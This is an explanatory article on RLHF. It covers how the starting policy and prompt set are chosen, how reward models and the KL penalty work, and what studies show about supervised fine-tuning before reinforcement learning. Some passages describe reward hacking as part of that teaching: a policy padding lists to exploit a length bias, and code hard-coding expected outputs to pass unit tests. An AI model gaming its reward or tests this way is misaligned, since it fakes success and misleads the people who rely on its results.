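# Choosing the starting policy and the prompts for reinforcement learning from human feedback

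## What are the starting policy and the prompt set?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model answers prompts, a scoring model trained on human comparisons rates the answers, and a training algorithm makes higher-rated answers more likely. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made it widely known.

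Before training begins, the developer chooses a starting policy, which is the model whose weights training will start from, and a prompt set, which is the collection of inputs to train on. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the rule is the language model itself, and an action is a whole answer to a prompt, called a completion. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) considers the data that goes into the process to be the largest factor in whether it succeeds, although most of the mathematics concerns the training algorithm.

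### From base model to reward model

The process begins with a base model, a network trained so far only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Given a question, it continues the text, and the continuation may or may not contain an answer. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, continuing an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about a deadline under a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

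Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on prompts paired with good answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers. One of the paper's sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A labeler writes such a list, and training raises the probability of that list, token by token. The resulting instruction-tuned model will usually give five ideas when asked for five, though their quality varies.

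The next stage deals with the quality. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine completions of the same prompt and asked for a ranking. On about 33,000 prompts they trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a completion and returns a single number. For each pair, with $y_w$ the completion the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

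where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 predicts a coin flip. A gap of 1 predicts that a labeler would choose the higher-scoring completion about 73% of the time. Only gaps matter to this loss, so the InstructGPT team shifted the whole scale until the labelers' own answers averaged zero.

### One prompt through one training step

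Reinforcement learning comes third. For the career prompt again, the algorithm might sample four completions from the current policy. One has five specific suggestions, and the reward model scores it 3. Two are bland but complete and score 1 each. The last stops after three ideas and scores −1. The average is 1, so the first completion scored higher than this policy usually does on this prompt, and the last scored lower.

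The algorithm now adjusts the weights $\theta$ roughly in proportion to

$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make completion $y$ more probable after prompt $x$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the completion was than expected. The update makes the completion more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative. Training then samples new completions from the slightly changed policy on other prompts, and repeats this process for thousands of batches or more.

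Two algorithms dominate the literature, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward used to compute the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward at every token, and computes the advantage relative to that prediction. PPO also clips the update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio between a completion's new and old probability outside a narrow interval around 1.

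*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of completions for one prompt. It computes each completion's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the completion's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The four career completions would get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

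### The objective, and why it has a penalty

If nothing else constrains it, this loop pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, and the reward model only estimates what people want. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what people want. For example, if labelers favoured longer lists, the reward model may have learned to treat length as a sign of quality, and a policy optimized enough against that model will pad its lists.

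Ouyang and colleagues tested how often their reward models predicted which completion a labeler would prefer. The models were right 72.4% of the time for labelers whose rankings were used in training, and 69.6% of the time for held-out labelers. The training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a good part of the error comes from disagreement between people. However, reinforcement learning favours the completions that the reward model overrates, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model's errors affect the policy.

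The usual protection is to charge the policy for moving away from a frozen model, the reference policy. With that charge, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right].$$

Here $D$ is the prompt set, $x$ is a prompt drawn from it, and $y$ is a completion sampled from $\pi$, the policy in training. Given the prompt, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that completion under the policy in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference policy. $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets how strongly differences from the reference policy are penalized, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and completions. The logarithm, averaged over completions, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence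 between the two policies, so this term is called the KL penalty. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they differ more.

Small changes in token probabilities add up over a completion. If the policy makes each of the 200 tokens in a completion 5% more probable than the reference policy does, the logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole completion is about 9.8. With $\beta$ at 0.05, this lowers the reward by about half a point.

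The objective also has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course that accompanies the book, derives. It is easiest to read as a rule about odds. For two completions $y_1$ and $y_2$ of the same prompt, the best possible policy $\pi_\star$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_\star(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y_2 \mid x)} = e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

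The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward, so the starting policy affects the result even when training is perfect. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and one completion scores a point higher than another but is a thousand times less likely under the reference policy. Perfect training multiplies its odds relative to the other completion by $e^2$, about 7.4, which still leaves it about 135 times less likely.

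At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the same point of reward multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million, so in theory the reference policy hardly matters. In practice, the choice of starting policy still matters under such a weak penalty, because the algorithm can only reward completions it has sampled, and early in training those samples come from a policy very close to the starting one.

### Three jobs for one model

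In InstructGPT, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model supplied the initial weights for reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of it served as the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues report that the completions labelers compared earlier in the process came mostly from SFT models, with some from models already trained with PPO. The team also built the reward model from the SFT model by replacing its output layer, and started PPO's value model from the reward model.

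When most of a reward model's training comparisons come from the instruction-tuned model, its scores are best supported for completions like that model's. For completions that differ more, its scores are extrapolations. Starting the policy at the instruction-tuned model and penalizing it for moving away therefore keeps most of training on completions for which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

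The starting policy, the reference policy and the starting point for the reward model can be different models. *DeepSeekMath* started the policy from the instruction-tuned model but the reward model from the base model. An iterative variant in the same work resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round and updates the reward model on fresh completions. Some recent systems have no reference policy because their developers dropped the KL penalty; Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, among them. It therefore helps to check which of these roles an experiment on starting policies changed. Swapping the initial weights while keeping an old reward model could well give a different result from rebuilding everything around a new starting model.

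### Prompts without answers

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used roughly 31,000 prompts, all of them requests that customers had sent to OpenAI, and none had human labels. The lack of labels is the main practical difference from SFT data. An SFT example includes both a prompt and the right response, so a developer can correct a fault by writing the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only the prompt, the policy generates the responses, and the reward model scores them.

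Lambert describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with the prompts as the starting states and the completion as an action that ends the episode, because in the standard set-up the completion doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Unlike a robot exploring a building, which can enter rooms its designers never considered, a language model in ordinary RLHF sees only the situations somebody put in the prompt set.

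The choice of prompts therefore determines which kinds of answers get corrected. If the set contains career questions but no medical ones, the reward model never scores a medical answer, even if it could judge one well. The policy's medical answers may still change, because all its behaviour depends on the same weights, but training doesn't check whether they improve. A prompt's value also depends on the starting policy, because reinforcement learning has little to improve if the instruction-tuned model already handles the prompt well.

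### Learned and verifiable rewards

The loop doesn't require a reward model. For a maths problem with a known answer, or a program with unit tests, a developer can use an automatic check instead, which researchers call a verifiable reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a very simple one, which is 1 if the completion's answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Each prompt then needs a known answer, but still doesn't need a worked solution to imitate.

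The choice of algorithm is a separate matter. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, observes that developers usually use PPO for RLHF and GRPO for verifiable rewards, but that either algorithm can be used for both. GRPO was first introduced with a learned reward model, even though it was applied to mathematics.

Much recent evidence about starting policies and prompts comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and only part of it applies to learning from human preferences. Findings that follow from sampling carry over best. For example, a policy that never produces a good completion gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce, however completions are scored.

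Findings about how long to train, or how far a policy can safely move, are much less reliable guides. Lambert judges verifiable rewards far less prone to over-optimization, the decline in real quality when training pushes too hard on an imperfect score, though a program can still pass its unit tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. So a starting policy that keeps improving for thousands of steps against an answer key, with no KL penalty, might deteriorate badly over the same distance against a reward model.

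The scores also differ. When every completion of a maths problem is wrong, all of them get 0, every GRPO advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A reward model will nearly always score completions of the career prompt differently, so the policy is updated whether the difference reflects quality or noise. This makes it less clear what "too hard" means for the career prompt than for a maths problem.

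Most of what people asked InstructGPT to do had no correct answer to check against. About 57% of Ouyang and colleagues' prompts were open-ended generation or brainstorming, while about 18% were classification or question answering.

### What has changed since InstructGPT

The three-stage pipeline worked well enough to become the template. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size in about 73% of comparisons, which roughly indicates how much the later stages improved a model that was already instruction-tuned. The final version also mixed some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, because PPO alone had somewhat reduced the model's performance on public benchmarks.

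Current pipelines have more stages, and RLHF is often neither the first reinforcement learning stage nor the last training step. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran SFT, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then more reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, then RLHF. The starting policy for RLHF was therefore a model that had already been through two rounds of other reinforcement learning.

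NVIDIA's next models added a step called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes as a supplement to running one reinforcement learning stage after another. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model goes through SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and RLHF, and then becomes a student. It writes completions, and specialist teacher models assign each token a probability, which can be higher or lower than the student's. One teacher is an alignment specialist trained with RLHF, so the final model learns human preferences partly from that teacher's probabilities. This teacher receives 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

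Reinforcement learning can also come before any separate SFT stage, as it did for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained five specialists with verifiers scoring the outcomes, merged their weights, and ran SFT at the end to repair the remaining gaps. But the starting checkpoint was no longer strictly a base model, since its late pretraining data already included instruction following and records of agents' work in the team's own chat format.

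## Why start from an instruction-tuned model?

Given a request for five ideas about career enthusiasm, a base model might list five ideas, but it might also continue with more questions of the same kind or with the rest of an imagined magazine page. A reward model would presumably score the lists higher, so reinforcement learning could in principle teach a base model to answer. Some developers have started from base models with success. But Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found in their survey of both methods, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that supervised fine-tuning usually comes first and that pipelines mixing the two are becoming more common.

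### Good completions have to turn up first

Reinforcement learning can only reward completions that the policy samples. Suppose a good completion has a probability of 0.001 on some prompt. The chance that a group of eight samples contains at least one good completion is $1-(1-0.001)^8$, or about 0.8%. If SFT first raises the probability to 0.2, the chance becomes 83%.

With a right-or-wrong reward, a GRPO group that contains no good completion gives the policy no learning signal. If the probability of a good completion is 0.001, this happens in about 124 of every 125 groups of eight. When a group does contain a single good completion, GRPO gives it a large advantage, about 2.6, and gives each of the others about −0.4, but this happens only about once per thousand completions.

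A learned reward model reduces the problem. It may score a completion that partly answers the question higher than one that drifts into an advertisement, so the policy can start improving before it has produced a good list. But this depends on how well the reward model ranks bad completions, and if it was trained on an instruction-tuned model's answers, its training data contains few completions that bad.

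*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the main purpose of its supervised stage as changing the distribution of the model's responses, so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration and less training overall. The team, at Anthropic, wanted a model that would respond to harmful requests by explaining its objections. They began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which typically gave harmful answers to such requests. They had it criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it, several times over, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. Reinforcement learning started from this fine-tuned model, with an AI model's judgements replacing human ones for harmlessness. If the starting model agrees in nearly every sample to a request such as help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, one of the paper's sample prompts, the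 algorithm has almost no objections to reward.

### Why more samples may not be enough

If rarity were the whole problem, a developer could simply draw more completions per prompt. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that on some prompts training would still be slow. They studied the expected gradient, which is the direction the weights would move if the algorithm could average over every possible completion instead of a handful. Their theorem states that

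$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\cdot \mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

Here $V(x;\theta)$ is the policy's average reward on prompt $x$, and $L$ is the length of the completion in tokens. The network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly those logits can respond to a change in the weights. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and STD is their standard deviation across completions sampled from the policy. When the standard deviation is close to zero, so is the gradient. The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so this holds whether the likely completions all score −0.8 or all score 0.9.

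The reason is easiest to see by writing the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Subtracting $V$ doesn't change the expected gradient, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own completions. If nearly every likely completion scores about the same, $r-V$ is close to zero for nearly all of them. A much better completion may exist, but its low probability gives it almost no weight in the average. The other factor, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, can't compensate, because the softmax that turns logits into probabilities limits how fast the logarithm of a token's probability can change as the logits change.

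To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose one adjustable logit sets the probability $p$ of a good completion with reward 1, and the only alternative is a bad completion with reward 0. The average reward is $p$, and its slope with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which is also the reward variance. The slope is about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001, and 0.16 when $p$ is 0.2. SFT on the good completion instead maximizes $\log p$, whose slope is $1-p$, which is nearly 1 when the completion is rare. If training follows these slopes in very small steps, reinforcement learning takes about 155 times as long to reach $p = 0.5$ from 0.001 as from 0.2. Starting from 0.001, SFT reaches 0.5 about 130 times faster than reinforcement learning.

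Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this gap for linear models. The time needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of $1/\mathrm{STD}$ for SFT.

They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. On three of the datasets, a considerable number of prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. These datasets included NarrativeQA, where the model has to answer a question about a passage, and ToTTo, where it has to describe a table in one sentence. They inspected outputs and found that the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task.

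PPO had less effect on prompts with little initial spread in reward than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread in reward and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under SFT. On ToTTo, it was 0.46 under PPO and 0.16 under SFT. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, it was 0.72 under both methods, because most prompts with little spread already had high rewards.

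Those correlations can't distinguish a vanishing gradient from bad luck in sampling, so the team also built small classification tasks in which they could compute the expected gradient exactly by checking the reward of every label. They pretrained each network to spread its guesses over several labels per example, then, for some examples, rewarded a label that pretraining had left out. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. This is the most convincing evidence because it rules out poor sampling, although the networks classified images and sentences rather than generating text.

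The usual adjustments did not help on the language tasks either. Higher learning rates, different sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output all failed to raise the training reward above what the default settings achieved, but a short SFT phase did raise it. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning after SFT with 40% of the usual optimization steps and 1% of the labeled inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The short SFT phase also greatly reduced the number of prompts with little spread in reward. If that result holds for larger models, a starting policy needs only enough SFT to make its completions differ in quality. Much longer SFT may reduce those differences by narrowing the range of completions the policy samples.

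The rewards in these experiments were automatic text metrics or, on some datasets, trained classifiers, not rewards learned from human preferences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought the argument closer to RLHF by including the KL penalty and extending the result from a single gradient to a whole training run. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the prompt set. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but it covers policies that generate text token by token, as language models do.

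Changing the optimizer is of limited help when a prompt's gradient is tiny. Adam, the standard choice, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so that prompt still contributes little compared with the others. GRPO rescales each prompt separately by dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards. This restores the size of the update but probably not its usefulness. If eight completions score within a few hundredths of one another, much of the difference may be error in the reward model, and the division amplifies that error too.

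Methods other than SFT can also make good completions appear. Jiang and colleagues describe one method that starts some of the policy's completions from the opening of an expert's answer, and another that alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on the hardest questions. Developers can also drop prompts on which the rewards hardly vary, but then the policy isn't trained on those prompts.

### The objective allows what sampling may never find

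The exact optimum of the objective, which appeared earlier as a rule about odds, shows that the KL penalty often isn't what holds rare behaviours back. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits the formula for this optimum to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023), and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a short derivation.

For a single prompt $x$, training tries to maximise the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's completions. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

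$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator, written $q(x,y)$ for short, resembles a probability distribution, but its values over all completions add up to some number other than 1. Call that sum $Z(x)$. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{q(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y q(x,y),$$

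and the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star\big)-\log Z(x).$$

Because $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, the best policy is the one with zero KL divergence, which is $\pi_\star$.

Suppose that 0.1% of the reference policy's completions show a desirable behaviour, that these all score one point higher than the rest, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to about 96%. This improves the objective, because the average reward rises by 0.96 and the penalty by only 0.64. But when a policy starts at 0.1%, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight completions contain the behaviour.

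The penalty does become the obstacle when $\beta$ is larger, as in the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.5, or when the behaviour is rarer. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, a behaviour that starts at a probability of one in a million would reach only about 2%. A behaviour with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. When the instruction-tuned model is also the reference policy, SFT can therefore both make good completions easier to sample and raise their probability at the optimum.

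Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the search. They measure a starting policy by its coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is roughly the number of completions one must draw from the starting policy before a high reward turns up by chance. In the example above it is 0.96 divided by 0.001, or about 960. If SFT had first raised the behaviour to 20%, it would be about 5.

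Their main negative result is that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling must draw a number of completions that grows with this coefficient, up to a ceiling set by $\beta$ and the range of the reward. The only exception is an algorithm that scores a sizeable fraction of all possible completions, which is infeasible for text. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any adjusted version of the policy as well as the original. The proof uses a case with a single good completion, unknown to the algorithm, that the starting policy rarely produces. The algorithm can search for it by guessing at adjustments to the policy, which takes a number of guesses that grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters, or by sampling from the starting policy until the good completion appears.

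Poor coverage increases the computation needed more than the feedback needed. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that samples many completions but scores relatively few, using the extra samples to decide which ones to score. The common methods have no such mechanism. Online DPO, which trains on pairs of its own fresh completions, needs a number of scored completions that also grows with the coverage coefficient in the worst case.

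The theory covers a simplified policy, comparable to a language model in which only the last layer can change. It also assumes the hardest case, in which only the hidden completion earns any reward. A reward model that gives partial answers some credit would make the search easier. The "base model" in the title means whichever model reinforcement learning starts from, which may already have been through SFT. The result therefore supports starting with good coverage, and SFT is one way to get it.

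### Reward models work best on familiar answers

A reward model trained mostly on answers from instruction-tuned models has to extrapolate when it scores a base model's rambling continuations. If training starts from a base model, the policy learns from those extrapolated scores at the start.

In 2025, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that had already been through SFT. The reward models differed in where their training comparisons came from, ranging from only pairs of the starting policy's own answers to only answers already in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A separate, stronger reward model labeled the comparisons in place of humans.

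The reward model trained only on the policy's own answers ranked pairs of those answers correctly 66.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the one trained only on UltraFeedback's answers. Guessing would give 50%, so training on the policy's own answers nearly doubled the margin over chance. On pairs of UltraFeedback's answers, the first model scored 63.0% and the second 76.2%. A model trained on an even mixture did almost as well as the better model on each set, scoring 64.0% on the policy's answers and 75.8% on UltraFeedback's. The team also found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to lead to reward hacking.

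Bai and colleagues avoided much of this mismatch for harmlessness by sampling the answer pairs for their preference model from the same fine-tuned model they then trained with reinforcement learning.

A reward model can rank every pair of completions correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the completions a particular policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues proved that the better of two reward models can therefore depend on the starting policy. In their construction, there are two good completions, and each reward function gives a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the first completion but almost never the second improves quickly under the reward function that favors the first. Under the other, it can take arbitrarily long to improve, because almost everything it samples gets the same score. The second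 reward function is better for a policy that sometimes produces the second completion but almost never the first. In the proof, these policies all start with the same average quality, so the difference comes entirely from what they sample.

To see whether this happens in practice, the team paired four public reward models with starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families and trained every combination. They measured real improvement with a stronger reward model that stood in for people, and the reward model that produced the most improvement depended on the starting policy. High reward variance did not guarantee success. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest variance for every policy and the largest increase in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for those increases to bring the best results on the stronger model.

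A developer who takes a reward model from a public leaderboard should therefore test it on samples from the intended starting policy, checking both its accuracy and how far apart its scores are. However, all the policies in these experiments had already been through SFT. The experiments support matching the reward model to the starting policy, and they give a reason to prefer an instruction-tuned start only because most reward models were trained on answers from instruction-tuned models.

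### Comparisons are too expensive to spend on format

Comparing a base model's completions would be a poor use of labelers' time, though it would also remove the mismatch. Suppose the base model answers the request in 30% of its samples. If labelers compare random pairs, both completions are answers in only 9% of cases. In 42%, one is an answer and the other isn't, so the comparison mostly teaches the reward model that answers are better than non-answers. In the remaining 49%, the labeler has to choose between two non-answers. With a model that answers 95% of the time, about 90% of the comparisons are between two answers, so labelers mostly judge which answer is better.

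SFT teaches the format with much less labeling, because a demonstration shows the model what to write at every token, whereas a comparison only shows which of two whole completions is preferred. This argument assumes that the base model doesn't already know the format. Razin and colleagues support that assumption, at least for GPT-2 and T5-base, by observing that pretrained models often continue the input. How much labeling SFT saves would depend on the base model. Recent pretraining data often contains conversations and instructions, so a current base model may answer far more often than 30% of the time.

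### Two tests without SFT

Two experiments from 2026 compared reinforcement learning with and without a preceding SFT stage, using automatic rewards. In both, even the version without SFT started from a model that its developer had already post-trained. The experiments therefore test only whether SFT on the particular task helps a post-trained model, not whether to start from a base model.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tried to train AI agents to prefer tools with limited permissions. In each simulated task, the agent could choose among three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, such as administrator access. Every ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. The reward was 1 for finishing the task with ordinary tools alone and −1 for using a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, with small positive rewards for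 outcomes in between and an adjustment for length and efficiency.

When Yang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward quickly fell to near zero and stayed there. When they first fine-tuned the model on 1,994 example sessions, the reward rose steadily to near its maximum. They suggest that without this fine-tuning, the model struggled to write valid tool calls and keep a session coherent, so failed attempts dominated training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 is a released reasoning model that had already been post-trained, although they call it a "raw pretrained model".

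That explanation fits the sampling argument, but SFT may also have taught the model much of the task itself, as well as making valid tool calls more likely. The example sessions came from a much larger model and demonstrated the behaviour that was rewarded, including weighing up each tool's permissions and retrying after an error. The experiment didn't include a version trained only on the format of tool calls, which would have separated the two effects.

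Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task with a stricter output format, in which a model reads a description of a business procedure and produces a diagram in a standard notation called BPMN. An automatic evaluation scores each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it follows the notation's rules), how easy it should be to understand, and how closely it matches a reference diagram. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct with a close relative of GRPO, both with and without SFT on 1,552 example diagrams.

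For Llama, under a reward that weighted the three scores equally, SFT added 0.262 to the syntax score, or about four more of the sixteen rules. Rombach and colleagues conclude that SFT was indispensable for this model. Their other runs make the size of the benefit look much less certain:

| Model and reward | Syntax score with SFT | Syntax score without SFT | Valid diagrams with SFT (of 105) | Valid diagrams without SFT (of 105) |
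|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, equal weights | 0.926 | 0.664 | 102 | 88 |
| Llama, equal weights, second implementation | 0.869 | 0.839 | 101 | 39 |
| Llama, extra weight on matching the reference | 0.801 | 0.867 | 38 | 93 |
| Qwen, equal weights | 0.888 | 0.875 | 101 | 94 |

The first two rows use mathematically equivalent rewards, computed by separately written code. In the second row, the syntax gap shrinks to 0.03, but the model without SFT produces a valid diagram for only 39 of the 105 test descriptions. Only valid diagrams are scored, so its 0.839 excludes most of its attempts. In the third row, the model without SFT does better on both measures. With one training run per setting, chance could explain much of these differences. The Llama runs are better evidence that training without SFT can fail badly than that SFT raises the score by 0.262.

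The SFT stage was useful even though it didn't make Llama good at the task. After SFT alone, Llama produced valid diagrams for only 36 of the 105 descriptions. If that rate applied equally to every training prompt, a group of four samples, the size used in this study, would contain at least one valid diagram about 81% of the time. That would often give the algorithm something to reward, and in the first two rows the number of valid diagrams rose to more than 100.

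SFT made no significant difference to Qwen's scores for syntax or ease of understanding, and it lowered the score for matching the reference by 0.032. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the released Qwen model could already handle the required format, and that SFT may have limited it to the patterns in the example diagrams. They recommend trying the untuned model, or reinforcement learning applied directly to it, on a small scale before committing to a separate SFT stage.

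## How much supervised training should come first?

OpenAI trained two kinds of supervised model for InstructGPT. The baseline that labelers compared with the finished system was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, which was trained on them for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* chose its supervised baseline by reward model score on held-out prompts rather than by loss on held-out demonstrations. The loss began to rise after one epoch, which is usually a sign of memorisation, but reward model scores and human ratings kept improving with more training.

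"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compares starting policies by running PPO from several SFT models and having labelers rate the results. The SFT models were trained for one or two epochs, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text in the mix. Only the 10% mix stood out, and PPO's performance did not otherwise seem sensitive to the choice.

This comparison tested the question directly with human ratings, but it covered a narrow range. It didn't include a 16-epoch start, so it doesn't show whether the best-rated supervised model would also have made the best starting policy. Later experiments with verifiable rewards suggest that it often doesn't.

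### Higher SFT scores and worse final models

For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, using more than a million GPU hours. They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct further SFT on maths solutions from the Llama-Nemotron dataset, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They then ran GRPO on the training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. For Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, they used the AceReasoner1.1 dataset for SFT and DeepScaleR for GRPO.

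Within each pairing, the SFT recipes differed in the number of examples, the number of epochs, or which examples the model saw. The score for each recipe is the best result from at least four reinforcement learning runs, measured as average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. Each run took up to five days on eight GPUs.

In one set of Llama runs, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. Repeating training data was one cause of the mismatch. With Mistral, eight epochs on a dataset gave a better SFT score than two, but a visibly worse model after reinforcement learning. In a Llama comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, a model trained on varied examples without repetition was 5% behind one trained on repeated examples after SFT, but about 6% ahead after reinforcement learning.

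Easy examples had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection, but led to much lower scores after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues point out that short solutions are closer to what the model already writes. The model can imitate them easily, but it learns less that reinforcement learning can build on.

In most of the experiments, two epochs of supervised training on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

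The Llama and Mistral models had already been instruction-tuned by their developers, so these results concern how much extra reasoning practice to add, rather than how much SFT a base model needs. Qwen3-4B-Base was a base model, and it behaved differently. SFT raised its score substantially, but after reinforcement learning, most SFT recipes did no better than reinforcement learning alone. Kang and colleagues left Qwen out of their statistical tests, so the predictors they recommend have support from only two models.

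### Pass@k

One of those predictors is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled completions is correct. To estimate it for a problem, a developer draws $n$ completions, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ completions that contain no correct answer. Averaging over problems gives the model's score.

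Suppose checkpoint A always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 50%. Checkpoint B answers every problem correctly in 3 of 8 samples, so its pass@1 is 37.5%. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight samples, only 5 miss all three correct answers, so its pass@4 is $1-5/70$, or 93%.

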